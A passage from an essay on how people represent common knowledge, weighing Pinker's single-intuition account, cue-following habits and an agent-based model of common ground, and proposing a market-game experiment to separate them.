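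People may instead have a single notion of a fact being out in the open, as Pinker (2025) suggests in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*. He thinks that we start to struggle at two layers of thoughts within thoughts, and that we most likely have in mind "the simple intuition" that an event is public. We can then work out particular levels if we need them. He compares our sensitivity to common knowledge to a sense organ, and according to the Harvard Gazette, he thinks we usually monitor common knowledge without being aware of it. Frith (2025), in *Sharing the World*, suggests that such an intuition might arise because we experience our surroundings as a set of facts independent of us, and so expect them to constrain other people in the same way.

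This interpretation explains why an announcement has a large effect while a second or third level of private knowledge makes little difference. It also fits how easily people make mistakes, since they could have a rough sense that something is "out there" when it isn't.

In an experiment Pinker describes, Gil Diesendruck and Lori Markson taught three-year-olds that a dumpling press was called a "mef". The children assumed that a stranger would know the word too, but they didn't assume that a stranger would know a fact they had learned about an object, such as that the experimenter's cat liked to play with it. Pinker presents this as evidence that children treat the meanings of words as common knowledge, but it supports less than that. The children only had to expect the stranger to know the word, which is one level. They didn't have to expect the stranger to know that they knew it.

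The remaining possibility is that people follow cues that have worked before. A loudspeaker, a shared glance or a full moon can lead people to coordinate even if they have no concept of publicity. Sbardolini points out that ants and bacteria coordinate on whatever stands out to them, without reasoning about knowledge, and that we may sometimes do the same. *Human and nonhuman norms* suggests that nested reasoning might help people settle which side of the road to drive on, but that the habit could then continue without it. Such reasoning is hard even for adults, so norms may seldom begin this way.

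A simulation shows that people could build up a shared culture without nested beliefs, but not that they do. In *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026), each simulated person keeps only one number for each piece of information, representing how certain she is that others know it. Pairs exchange information and accept or reject it. The whole population can settle on the same information, split into groups or lose any common ground, depending on how people respond and what a sender concludes from silence.

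The cartoons count against the simplest version of the cue reading. Each version had the same guards, library and spilled coffee, and differed mainly in who could see whom. Participants who noticed the difference were doing more than reacting to a familiar signal. But their task was to judge what others knew, and people may not use this ability when they have to act quickly themselves.

The evidence therefore fits a single notion of openness better than an implicit grasp of every level, but it doesn't show how often people rely on that notion rather than on habit. A variant of the market game could help separate the two. The experimenters could tell the baker that the butcher's speaker was broken, then announce the price over the loudspeaker. A baker acting from habit would still make hot dog buns, while one who understood why announcements matter would go back to dinner rolls.
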